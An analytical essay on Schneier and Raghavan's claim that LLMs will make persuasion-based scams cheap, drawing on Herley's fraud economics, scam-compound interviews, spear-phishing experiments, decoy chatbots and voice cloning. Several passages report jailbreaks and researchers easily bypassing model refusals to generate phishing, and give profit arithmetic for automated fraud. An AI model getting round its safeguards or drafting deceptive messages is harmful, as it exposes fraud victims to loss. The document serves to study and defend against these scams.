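# Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on AI-scaled email scams and the economics of fraud

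## What the 2023 essay argued

In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argued that fraudsters could use large language models (LLMs) to talk people into paying. LLMs are AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and can then write and hold a conversation. They thought fraudsters already get enough replies but lack the time to persuade each person themselves. Schneier and Raghavan considered this a larger danger than phishing, the sending of deceptive messages meant to make people click a link, pay money or give up data. Phishing had been the focus of much of the early worry about LLMs, which police and security researchers began to raise within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022.

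Bruce Schneier is a security technologist who has written more than a dozen books and lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to Schneier on Security's *About Bruce Schneier*. Barath Raghavan joined the computer science faculty of the University of Southern California in 2018 and co-leads its networked systems lab. Wired published their essay on 4 April 2023, and Schneier posted the same text on his blog six days later under a plainer title, *LLMs and Phishing*. Raghavan dates the essay to January 2023 on his university home page, *Barath Raghavan*. That must be a mistake, because the text mentions GPT-4 and ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI did not announce until March.

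### How a long scam runs

Schneier and Raghavan mainly had in mind a scam that takes weeks or months. The fraudster poses as a lover or a friend, builds trust through chat, and then steers the victim into a fake investment. They called it pig butchering, the usual name at the time, which comes from fraudsters' talk of fattening a victim before the slaughter. INTERPOL (2024) has since urged people to say "romance baiting" instead, because it considers the older term stigmatising.

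Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) describe scam work in detail in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers, and five victims. They call the three stages of a scam Hook (contact), Line (trust-building) and Sinker (extraction).

Workers make contact by sending "wrong number" texts or messages from dating profiles in bulk, often from accounts set up with identity documents that cost $70 to $100. In the first few exchanges, a worker has to find out the person's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investing experience. The team then drops people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. It invites promising targets to move to an encrypted app, where the dating site's or social network's safeguards can't monitor the conversation.

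In the next stage, which is long, the worker writes every day, mirrors the target's interests and tells an invented life story from a playbook. One trafficking survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty business. The operation chose that trade because most men would not ask much about it and because it made her look financially independent. The worker brings up investing gradually, as friendly mentoring.

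Once the target trusts the worker, senior staff take over and bring the victim onto a fake trading site. One worker had heard that such a site costs a little over $200. The site shows large gains, and the victim can often withdraw some real money early on, which makes the gains believable. The staff then press the victim to invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, they invent fees, account freezes or system errors and collect even more money. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

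In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust-building, while the other 13% handled management, extraction, money laundering and technical work. The figure covers only that division and combines outreach with conversation, so it cannot show how much of the labour is conversation. But the insiders said that operators screen people early because trust-building takes so much time, which suggests that conversation is a large part of the work.

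### Persuasion as the bottleneck

Schneier and Raghavan's central claim is that human-run scams are limited by the slow work of persuading those who answer, not by the difficulty of reaching people. They drew on the researcher Cormac Herley, who in 2012 explained the absurd "Nigerian prince" email as a way to put off everyone except the people most likely to pay. Schneier had posted Herley's abstract on his blog, Schneier on Security, in *Far-Fetched Scams Separate the Gullible from Everyone Else* (2012).

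Schneier and Raghavan wrote that computer science students everywhere were asking ChatGPT for phishing emails and testing whether these drew more clicks or replies than ordinary spam. They thought the experiment was interesting and easy to run, and expected the results to vary wildly with the details. But they objected that it measures how well scammers attract replies, when the scarce resource is the staff to handle them. Suppose a gang has the staff for 500 conversations (a number chosen only for illustration) and already gets more replies than that. A better opening email would add to the replies waiting for an answer but bring in little extra money, whereas software that can hold the conversations would let the gang handle more than 500.

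Schneier and Raghavan's argument contrasts fairly sharply with official thinking at the time. In *ChatGPT* (2023), a report dated 27 March, the European police agency Europol focused mostly on the message itself. Europol said that criminals with only basic English could now impersonate a company or a person convincingly, and could produce such texts faster and in greater numbers. It spent only half a sentence on ChatGPT's ability to respond to messages in context, the ability that matters most to Schneier and Raghavan.

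The point about clicks has a limit, because much phishing needs no conversation. Once someone types a password into a fake login page, the attacker has what he wanted, so the share of people who click is close to the quantity that matters. Schneier and Raghavan's argument is about frauds in which the victim has to be persuaded over time. They did not distinguish these from password phishing, and the title of the blog version, "LLMs and Phishing", blurs the difference further.

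### What an LLM would change

In early 2023, the standard complaint about LLMs was that they "hallucinate", meaning that they make things up and state them with confidence. Schneier and Raghavan agreed that this is a problem for most practical uses, but they thought it would help an LLM persuade scam targets, because a scammer doesn't have to stick to the truth and mainly needs an answer to whatever the target says, whether the target is hostile, teasing or convinced. This seems right for a single exchange. The essay does not address scams that last several weeks, in which an impostor also has to remember what he made up earlier.

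They also expected a larger pool of victims. Few people believe that a king's son wants to share his fortune with them, but Schneier and Raghavan argued that many more would fall for a subtle and flexible correspondent. The disguises they listed were ordinary: a lonely stranger looking for romance, a cryptocurrency about to soar, and a sound-looking financial website with excellent returns. They did not estimate how much larger the pool is. This claim depends on the one about labour, because a believable opening also attracts many people who will chat for a while and never pay, and a scammer can tolerate them only if chatting takes little labour.

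Schneier and Raghavan's boldest claim was that a single scammer with a laptop "can now run hundreds or thousands of scams in parallel", at any hour and in any language. The claim drew on events of the previous month. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had built an LLM named LLaMA and shared it with approved researchers and government organisations, but it leaked onto the message board 4chan. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that anyone could now download it, alter it and use it as they liked.

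LLaMA was more useful to a lone criminal because it could run on a laptop instead of in a data centre. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running two versions of it on his own laptop on 10 and 11 March, using a free program that the developer Georgi Gerganov had released on the 10th. The program stores the model's numbers at lower precision, which shrinks the smaller version to 4 gigabytes and the larger to just under 8. Meta's researchers had reported that the larger version beat GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on most benchmarks. Willison put "automated romance scams" second on a short list of likely harms, three weeks before the Wired essay appeared.

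A laptop that can run a model may not be able to run a thousand cons with it. Text chat works even when replies are slow, so one machine can serve many people in turn, but how many depends on its speed. Schneier and Raghavan gave no figure for that.

Schneier and Raghavan also thought LLMs would soon be able to act as well as write. OpenAI had just announced plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT fetch current information, run computations and use other companies' services. They wrote that plugins and LangChain, a toolkit for connecting LLMs to other software, could let a scam bot use the internet much as a person does. In its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI warned that plugins could help people who "defraud, mislead, or abuse others", and disclosed that its own testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent emails.

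Schneier and Raghavan also argued that an LLM combined with files from data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about individuals, makes a tool well suited to scams tailored to one person. Security people call such tailored deceptive messages spear phishing. They wrote that only nation-states could once mount targeted attacks on individuals, which is a little too simple, because ordinary criminals had for years been impersonating company bosses to get employees to send money. It is more defensible to say that LLMs reduce the effort of tailoring enough for criminals to use it on people who are not worth an hour of research.

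Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, predicted that AI would change the "speed, scale, and scope" of hacking, a word he uses for exploiting any system of rules, including tax codes. He imagined millions of text bots working around the clock, but they overwhelmed political debate rather than committing fraud. *Prepare for AI Hackers*, a later Harvard Magazine article about his book *A Hacker's Mind*, includes sophistication as a fourth item. The 2023 essay uses the same scheme, covering scope and scale in one paragraph and sophistication in the next. It adds the labour bottleneck as a reason why scale in particular should matter so much to fraud.

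### Safeguards, defence and forced labour

Companies such as OpenAI train and configure their models to refuse harmful requests. Schneier and Raghavan did not expect this to stop scammers, and called most of these protections "only skin-deep". Users had found jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round the restrictions, for ChatGPT, Bing Chat and GPT-4 within minutes of each release, and a jailbreak that works once usually generalises. The leak of LLaMA strengthens their case further. As Willison observed, companies had limited control over a model while they ran it themselves, and they lose even that when people run it on their own machines.

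In the essay's only sentence on the prospects for defence, Schneier and Raghavan wrote that it "can and will catch up", but that the ratio of signal to noise will drop dramatically first. They named no defence and did not say how long this period would last. Schneier's 2021 essay also predicts a dangerous transition before defenders gain the long-run advantage, because they can use AI to find and fix flaws in software or a tax code before anyone exploits them. That reasoning does not obviously apply to fraud. Nobody can fix a lonely person's vulnerability in advance, so the fixes would have to be made elsewhere, perhaps in banks or in email and messaging services.

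One commenter on the blog version, published on Schneier on Security, proposed using LLMs to waste scammers' time. Another replied that people who fall for scams would rarely own such a tool, and put more hope in email and social media companies. A third doubted that LLMs would make scams much more profitable.

Schneier and Raghavan also noted that criminal groups in Asia kidnap or indenture thousands of people to run scams. The sites are now usually called scam compounds, and the workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed described threats of violence for missed quotas and inflated charges that kept them in debt, including a bill one received for "breathing seaside air". If software takes over the conversations, gangs may no longer need to abuse people in this way, but they and many others could defraud far more victims. Schneier and Raghavan left open the moral question of which consideration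 weighs more. They assumed that the software would replace the workers, but a gang could instead give the workers the software and raise their quotas.

### Forecast and fact in April 2023

Some of Schneier and Raghavan's claims were about the present. Compact LLMs ran on personal computers, data brokers sold files, and jailbreaks circulated freely. They also wrote that a scammer "can now" run thousands of scams in parallel, but this was a claim about what was possible, and they cited no scammer who had done it.

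The rest of the essay was a forecast. Schneier and Raghavan wrote that LLMs "are about to change" the labour limit and will make scams "more profitable than ever". They predicted that the world will have to live with "a billion, or 10 billion, scammers that never sleep", which is best read as a figure of speech. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Schneier is a fellow, also announced the essay as a prediction of a future wave of scams.

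The essay gives no date more specific than "about to." Schneier and Raghavan gave no figure for past or expected losses, so a small or slow rise in fraud would be hard to count as evidence for or against their argument. They also gave no costs, though a gang that already has coerced workers will compare what a month of conversation costs with a model and with a person.

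## Why cheap conversation changes which victims are worth pursuing

How much work a conversation takes determines which victims are worth a scammer's time. Schneier and Raghavan took this idea from Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, who had worked it out mathematically. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley described the scammer's problem as one of sorting. Only a few of the people who answer a scam email will ever pay, and the scammer can't be sure which ones without putting in the work.

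### Herley's model

The model uses six quantities:

- N is the number of people the scammer could pursue.
- d is the victim density, the share of those people who are viable targets, meaning that they would end up paying.
- G is the net gain from pursuing a viable target.
- C is the cost of pursuing someone, which the scammer loses if the person never pays.
- tp, the true positive rate, is the share of viable targets whom the scammer pursues.
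- fp, the false positive rate, is the share of everyone else whom the scammer pursues.

To pursue someone is to spend effort on them, for example by answering their reply. The scammer pursues d·tp·N viable targets and gains G from each, but also pursues (1−d)·fp·N other people and loses C on each. The expected return is therefore

(d·tp·G − (1−d)·fp·C)·N

For a scammer who pursues everyone, tp and fp both equal 1, and the return is positive only if

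d > C/(G+C)

If one person in a hundred is viable, a scam makes money only when a success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. Ordinary spam easily meets this condition because one more email costs almost nothing, but a con that takes weeks of chat may well not.

A scammer who can't afford to pursue everyone has to choose. Herley assumed that the scammer gives each person a score, based on clues such as where they live or work, and pursues those above a cut-off. Viable targets tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the cut-off brings in more viable targets along with more people who will never pay, and the mix gets worse the lower it goes. The scammer should stop when the next few viable targets bring in just enough to cover the extra failures. At that point, the small rise in tp divided by the small rise in fp equals

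((1−d)/d)·(C/G)

On a graph of tp against fp, this ratio is the slope of the curve at the scammer's most profitable point. A steep slope means the scammer should be very choosy. The slope is steeper when viable targets are rare or when conversation costs a lot compared with what a victim yields.

Herley explained the absurdity of the "Nigerian prince" email as a way to get gullible people to identify themselves. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long exchange that takes work, and the scammer can't otherwise tell who is gullible. Nearly everyone deletes a story about stolen millions and corrupt West African officials, and the few who answer are unusually likely to pay. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. Herley thought a less outlandish email would almost certainly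 get more replies, including more from viable targets, but would earn less because the scammer would waste so much time on people who back out.

In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Herley argued more generally that criminals who prey on internet users need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of people they attack or an efficient way of finding viable targets. The absurd email helps scammers find those targets, while an LLM that can hold the conversation would reduce the cost of each conversation.

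### What a lower cost does

Suppose one person in a hundred is viable and a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. The slope is then 99 × 1/9, or 11. On Herley's example curve, a randomly chosen viable target outscores a randomly chosen other person 90% of the time. On that curve, the scammer should pursue 34% of viable targets and 1.3% of everyone else.

If software cuts C to an eleventh and G stays the same, the slope falls to 1, and the scammer should pursue 81.8% of viable targets and 18.2% of everyone else. Herley gave both points on the curve but did not study a fall in cost, so the comparison below is a new calculation from his formulas. This example uses an elevenfold cut because it leads to a point he gave, and the figure is not an estimate of what LLMs save.

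| Per million people | Original cost | One-eleventh of the cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims who pay | 3,400 | 8,180 | 2.4 times |
| People who talk but never pay | 12,870 | 180,180 | 14 times |
| Everyone in conversation | 16,270 | 188,360 | 11.6 times |
| Profit, in units of the original C | 17,730 | 57,240 | 3.2 times |

When the cost falls, the number of victims rises much less than the number of people the scammer pursues. For each person who pays, the scammer pursues about four who don't at the original cost and 22 at the lower cost. Most of the additional conversations would be with people who lose no money. These figures illustrate Schneier and Raghavan's warning that the signal-to-noise ratio will drop.

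Even at the lower cost, the scammer does best by being selective, since pursuing the whole million would exactly break even. The calculation holds G fixed, but G is a net gain, so it should rise a little when talking to paying victims gets cheaper too. Allowing for that, profit rises about 3.6 times.

Cheap conversation also reduces a scammer's risk of going broke. Herley pointed out that a scammer on a small budget can't just maximize expected profit, because the money may run out before the first victim pays. If each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a scammer with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all without finding a victim. At an eleventh of the cost, the same money covers 5,500 attempts, and that chance falls to about 0.4%. The lone scammer with a laptop, whom Schneier and Raghavan had in mind, therefore probably benefits more from this reduced risk than a gang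 that can survive a bad month.

### A lower cost or a larger pool

Schneier and Raghavan described two effects that are separate in Herley's model. Software that runs many conversations at once lowers C, the cost of pursuing each target. Subtler scams raise d, the fraction of targets who can be defrauded, because they can fool people who would laugh at the Nigerian prince.

The second effect could matter more for the number of victims. If d in the same example rises tenfold, to one person in ten, and C stays the same, the slope again falls from 11 to 1, but the number of victims rises 24-fold and the number of people pursued about 15-fold. (Herley made this comparison in reverse, as a fall in density.) The scammer now pursues about two people who never pay for each one who does, down from four. The warning about noise therefore depends on conversation getting cheaper, because a larger pool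 of victims would by itself make the scammer's work less wasteful.

This generously assumes that the scammer can sort people as well as before. Believing the prince's story identifies someone as a likely victim much more clearly than being open to a friendly stranger does.

In practice the two effects are linked, because a believable con was always possible but took more work per person. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc.*, Manish Goregaokar argued that LLMs are "attacking the cost side" of sophisticated fraud, so people who felt safe because they could spot the Nigerian scam should expect better scams. In Herley's terms, the scammer can switch to a con with a higher d once its C has fallen.

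Both effects should make opening messages more plausible, because scammers have less need to deter doubters, and should lead scammers to drop fewer people once a conversation has started.

The second prediction is the better test for romance-baiting scams, because they had plausible openings before LLMs. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) dates these scams to China in early 2016. Victims lose so much that C/G can be low even with human workers, and the gangs do much of their filtering in the first days of chat rather than with the opening message. According to Gressel and colleagues, they look for money, loneliness and an eagerness to connect. If LLMs make chat much cheaper, this early screening should become less strict.

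### From the model to a forecast

Herley explained the Nigerian email without data on which emails make money, as Umbres objected in *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a post on the Cognition and Culture website. Herley counted the emails scammers send, and most of those could come from beginners who earn nothing while a few people with better stories do well.

Umbres also offered other explanations. Newcomers may copy the relatives and friends who brought them into the business. A Nigerian scammer who claims to be Romanian would struggle to produce Romanian documents or bank accounts, and some victims travel to check that the deal is real. In one story Umbres had heard, con artists received an American "partner" in government offices, where one of them played a minister. If habit and geography explain the email, automating the conversation would not necessarily change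 it much.

The objection is weaker against the general point about costs. The screening in scam compounds is better evidence for that point than the wording of the emails, because insiders attributed the screening to the labour of building trust. Still, the model cannot forecast losses without real values for d, G and C, and Herley thought that even scammers could learn these only by trial and error. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, later used a similar comparison of revenue and cost to estimate profits from phishing emails.

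C also includes much more than conversation. As Herley put it, "few programs output cash". Criminals can steal passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit money mules, people whose bank accounts they use to pass on the stolen money. Cheaper conversation could cut C eleven-fold, as above, only if conversation made up at least 91% of C. If it makes up half, even free conversation only halves C.

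The conversation itself can now be extremely cheap. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten LLMs play both the buyers and a marketplace seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. All 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each, and the buyer paid in 737 of them. Squire wrote the buyers to be persuadable, so the payment rate is weak evidence of how real people would respond. The cost is more informative, though these chats were short and the paying buyers typically gave in by the third turn. Squire noted that a real scam would also need a listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money.

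A romance-baiting gang must also pay for fake trading platforms, launderers and skilled closers, the senior staff who take the victims' money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that closing is too critical to hand to software, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. They also said that trafficked labour is still cheaper than AI, so for these gangs even the part of C that software could reduce may not have fallen yet.

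Rival scammers are another problem for the forecast. Herley's model has a single attacker, but if conversation gets cheap for one scammer, it gets cheap for others who draw on the same pool of victims. Herley and Dinei Florêncio made this argument about phishing in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008). They compared phishers to herders who overgraze a common pasture. New phishers keep arriving until the average one earns no more than he could doing something else. "The more automated, the lower the barrier to entry," Herley told Dark Reading in *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, and he expected the return to fall as well.

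This counts against Schneier and Raghavan's claim that LLMs will make scams "more profitable than ever", at least for the average scammer. The public could still be worse off, because many poorly paid scammers can do more damage than a few rich ones.

### Decoy victims

Herley proposed using the scammer's sorting problem as a defence. If defenders supply plausible targets who will never pay, the density of real victims falls and the scammer has to be choosier. The effect is strongest where victims are already rare. In one of his examples, where a success brings in 20 times what a failure costs, a fall in density from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the number of victims 45-fold, while a fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million cuts it 3,500-fold. Volunteers known as scam-baiters already wasted scammers' time this way, but they did it by hand and mostly for fun.

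Readers of Schneier on Security had similar ideas in 2012. One suggested that everyone answer scam emails with a paragraph from a news site. Another replied that scammers could filter out pasted text and that a cautious request to hear more would work better. A third objected to the whole approach because a choosier scammer might take more from each of the most vulnerable people. Someone answered that scammers already have every reason to take as much as they can from each victim.

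LLMs can now write the cautious replies. Spokoyny and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built a system called Chatterbox to study long scams by talking to the scammers. It had 37 invented personas, each with a life story, a daily routine and a set of synthetic selfies. Strangers had to message the personas first, on Truth Social or Bluesky, and the conversation could then move to WhatsApp.

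Over seven weeks in summer 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact and Chatterbox engaged 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44.3 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest lasted 46 days. The scammers sent about two messages for every one they received. The LLM cost about $2 a day at peak usage, excluding phones, other infrastructure and staff time.

The scammers acted as though wasted conversation lost them money. They asked whether the persona was a real person, and in a fifth of conversations they asked for a selfie. Some used "alaye", a codeword Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another. One message containing it reads, in translation, "It costs us money to waste time with him".

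This is good evidence that software can pose as a victim for weeks, with some human help. Staff approved the early exchanges, selfies and moves to WhatsApp, and checked even the automated conversations after every ten messages from the scammer. Spokoyny and colleagues did not measure what the scammers lost, so their study doesn't show that decoys reduce fraud. Starting a conversation may also be harder when the decoy writes first. In *Send to which account?*, Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025) used LLMs to contact scammers more than 2,600 times over five months, and only 48.7% answered the first message.

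Decoys also become less effective when scammers automate, because each wasted conversation costs the scammer less. In the worked example above, decoys would have to outnumber real people by about ten to one to make the scammer as choosy as before the elevenfold cut in cost. That assumes decoys get the same range of scores as ordinary people. Far fewer might be enough if they looked lonely and well off.

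In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) simulated a contest between an automated scammer and automated decoys. The scammer keeps revising its estimate of whether it is talking to a real victim, while the decoy tries to last long enough to learn which mule account the money should go to. With the baseline settings, the scammer began to lose money when decoys made up between 55% and 60% of its contacts. That share would be very hard to reach in practice, and the researchers present the threshold as a property of their model, not a prediction.

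When they cut the simulated scammer's cost per turn to an eighth, its average payoff per conversation rose from 29.3 to 40.1 points. But it also stayed longer with decoys and gave away more mule accounts, so its 50 accounts lasted for only 543 conversations instead of 758. Multiplying the average payoff by the number of conversations gives a total of about 22,200 points before the cut and 21,800 after it. The lower cost didn't increase the total because the scammer ran out of accounts sooner and could not recruit more in the model.

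## Personalised emails and cloned voices

Schneier and Raghavan expected LLMs to make spear phishing cheap enough to use on ordinary people. Schneier later helped test this with Heiding, Lermen and colleagues in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), the journal version of their 2024 preprint. That experiment and a larger German one both support the claim about cost, but their results differ on how well the emails work. Neither experiment tracked what people did after clicking.

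### Two experiments with real recipients

Heiding and colleagues built a tool that searches the web for information about a person, writes a profile of them, and composes and sends an email based on it. The tool ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models from 2024 that are now far behind the best. The researchers recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups. In the group that got ordinary phishing, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for fully automated emails, 56% for automated emails that a person had checked, and 54% for an email written by human experts.

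The tool's profiles were accurate and sufficient for 88% of people, and in 4% of cases it profiled the wrong person. Each email cost about four cents. Two of the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, which took them about 34 minutes per target, most of it spent on research. Most models refused openly malicious requests, but the researchers easily got around these safeguards, and no model refused to research a target.

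The tie with human experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group had only about 25 people. The 54% for automated emails was 14 people out of 26, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 71%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join a research project, whereas the tool wrote a new one for each person. Participants had also given their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find online than strangers.

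In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, starting with only their email addresses. They found public information on 4,010 of them. The researchers then used small models on their own hardware to profile these people and write the emails, which took about 45 seconds and cost about $0.03 per email.

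| Type of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | about 4% |
| Personalised, fully automated | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised, automated, checked by a person | 56% | not tested |
| Written by human experts | 54% (one email for the whole group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |

Czybik and colleagues say the automated emails almost tripled the click rate of generic phishing. But most of their generic emails went to people with no public information, who seem to click less on any phishing email. Roughly 6% of the approximately 600 people with public information who got a generic email clicked. The personalised emails got less than twice that click rate, though this comparison is based on only about 35 clicks.

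The German study also gives a better test against human writers. A senior researcher spent five minutes looking up each of 100 people and two minutes writing to each of them. These emails got 2.4 times the click rate of the automated ones, which were also written for individual recipients. A skilled person may not have the same advantage over stronger models, since Czybik and colleagues found in a small trial that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their local models did.

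The 54% and 10% click rates came from experiments with different participants and different models. The Braunschweig staff had regular phishing training and knew that a test was coming in the next few weeks, so they were more wary than people reading a normal inbox. Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive emails, which made them less wary. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the rate a criminal should expect.

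More information about a person did not make the automated emails work better. About 12% of people with small or medium profiles clicked, but only 6.3% of those with the largest did, and a generic email did nearly as well in that group. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more and departed further from the facts when given more material. Schneier and Raghavan had expected files from data brokers to make LLMs good at targeting individuals. These results suggest that, at least for weak models, a few facts are enough and more may add little.

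Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) had already written in a Harvard Business Review article, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, that automation cuts the cost of phishing by more than 95%. They also described an earlier trial with 112 people, in which 37% clicked on emails written by GPT-4 and 74% on emails that experts wrote using a set of persuasion guidelines. The models probably improved between that trial and the next one, but comparing the two results doesn't show by how much, because the emails and participants also changed.

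### What a click is worth

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what a phisher would earn. Expected profit per email is

p·m·q − k − w·t

where p is the click-through rate, m is the money from a successful attack, q is the conversion rate (the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker), k is the fixed cost of an email, w is the hourly wage the phisher could earn elsewhere, and t is the time spent in hours. They set m at $136, based on industry estimates.

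Take their middle conversion rate of 2.35% and a phisher who could otherwise earn $2.25 an hour, roughly the global average wage. Before wages, an automated email brings in

0.538 × $136 × 2.35% − $0.05 = $1.67

At one email a minute, that comes to about $100 an hour, or $98 after subtracting the wage. A human expert earns slightly more per email, $1.72, but takes half an hour to write each one, so makes only about $1.20 an hour. At the average US wage, the expert would earn much more in an ordinary job, while automated phishing would still earn about $66 an hour more than that job.

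A phisher first has to build the tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimate would take 260 hours of an engineer's time and cost $16,120. Each target yields about $1.63 after wages, so the tool pays for itself after 9,878 targets. That number falls to 2,832 at the highest conversion rate they considered and rises to 45,860 at the lowest.

These results depend heavily on the click rate. If 10% of people click, as in Braunschweig, the same formula gives about $14 an hour instead of $98, and a break-even point of roughly 69,000 targets. The scam is still profitable for someone who can reach that many people.

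The paper's most quoted economic claim is that AI makes phishing "up to 50×" more profitable in large campaigns. The ratio means little when the expert's profit is so close to zero. In the case above, automated phishing earns 82 times as much per hour as the expert does. With the highest conversion rate, both earn more, but the ratio falls to 36. Kao, a co-author, gives the 50-fold figure as a cut in costs in a LessWrong summary, which is a different claim.

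A bigger problem is that the model leaves out the work of turning a click into money. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge this and say their profit estimates are probably too high as a result. This work is the most important cost for Schneier and Raghavan's argument, and a large part of what Herley called C.

By a rough calculation from the same figures, profit would fall from $98 to about $13 an hour if a worker on the same wage had to spend ten minutes on each person who clicks. An hour of automated emailing produces about 32 clicks, so following them up would bring the total to more than six hours of work, and on average fewer than one of those clicks leads to a payment. At around 80 minutes per click, the profit would disappear. Romance-baiting workers spend far longer than that on a target.

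So cheap emails alone would not help much with a fraud that needs a long conversation, as Schneier and Raghavan had argued. The omission matters less for password theft.

The conversion rates are also uncertain. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figures for phishing, so they borrowed rates from legitimate marketing: 0.6% in real estate, 7.9% in food and drink, and a median of 2.35% across industries. Someone who has fallen for a fake email may be easier to exploit than a shopper, or may notice the deception before typing in a password. Automation is more profitable than manual phishing at all three rates, which makes that ranking more believable than any of the dollar amounts.

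### Can filters catch the emails?

The 2023 essay predicted that defence would catch up, and one obvious way is to have an LLM read incoming mail. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each of 381 emails was. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. The ten it missed were all conventional phishing emails from public collections and similar sources, and it caught every AI-written email. With the same cut-off for suspicion, GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails that had gone to real participants.

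The result on false alarms is weak because only 18 of the emails were legitimate. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of all email is phishing. At that rate, even if a filter wrongly flagged only 1% of legitimate mail, about half of its warnings would be false.

Defenders also have to scan every email, while attackers pay only for the ones they send. Heiding and colleagues estimated that scanning with newer models would cost between $3.36 and $8.94 per thousand emails. If ten of those thousand are phishing, the defender spends 34 to 89 cents for each phishing email, compared with the attacker's five cents. Scanning can still be worthwhile because one successful attack costs much more than a scan, and the researchers think it may already be so in some circumstances.

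At Braunschweig, the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only one of 3,949 emails when Czybik and colleagues tested them. The university had, at their request, exempted their server from filtering during the experiment itself. A defence that works on a test set therefore will not necessarily protect an inbox. Neither study tested an attacker who keeps rewriting emails until they get through.

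### Borrowing a trusted voice

The 2023 essay covers only text. A voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, gives fraudsters another way to avoid the slow work of winning trust. A scammer can use a clone to impersonate someone the victim already cares about, rather than spend weeks building a relationship as workers in romance-baiting scams do.

The scammer usually invents an emergency, such as a daughter who has hit someone's car or a grandson who needs bail, and says the money has to arrive at once. Bradley's *Audio Deepfakes* (2024), a law firm's guide to the subject, explains that the fear and urgency of hearing a loved one in danger can overcome a person's scepticism. Demanding money immediately also helps the scammer because the lie only has to last until the victim pays.

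Speech Technology's *The Voice Fraud Threat Is Real* describes a call to the writer's father from someone who sounded like his granddaughter. The caller said that police had arrested her because a friend had drugs on him, and that she needed $7,500 for bail. He was to send the cash to an address in Miami, although the arrest had supposedly happened in New York. He sent the money, and his sons took steps to stop the shipment when they heard about it.

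In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, first published in IEEE Spectrum, Schneier and Raghavan (2025) wrote that a few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice. *AI Voice Cloning*, by the security company Trend Micro, puts the figure at three seconds and says the sample can come from a social media video or a voicemail greeting. According to Cloudwards' *Protecting Your Family from AI Voice Cloning Scams*, Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful protection against voice-cloning fraud.

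The scammer still has to find out who is related to whom, get a phone number, and have a person or software conduct the call. There do not seem to be good figures for the cost per attempt. It is surely much less than the cost of a month of daily chat, but a panicked relative will usually pay only once, while a fake investment site can take money from the same victim for months. The relative can also discover the truth by ringing the person whose voice was cloned.

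### Schneier on cloned voices

In February 2024, Schneier (2024) wrote on his blog about deepfake fraud, which uses AI-made imitations of real people. In May, he described scammers who faked a BBC presenter's voice, convinced a company that it was dealing with her, and collected money meant for her. The company was paying money it owed, not acting in panic. One commenter pointed out that a call or email to the BBC would have exposed the fraud.

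In a 2025 essay, Schneier and Raghavan proposed that all talking AIs pass their speech through a ring modulator, an effect film-makers once used to make actors sound like robots, so that anyone could recognise a machine within a second in any language. A scammer who runs his own software would leave the effect out. They answered that most uses will go through popular services from major companies. The effect would help with ordinary customer-service calls, but scammers have the strongest reason not to comply.

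In December 2025, Schneier passed on an FBI warning about criminals who claim to have kidnapped someone and send the family a faked photo or video as proof. He guessed that the scam rarely works, "so criminals will be figuring out how to automate it". This applies the 2023 essay's reasoning to faked images.

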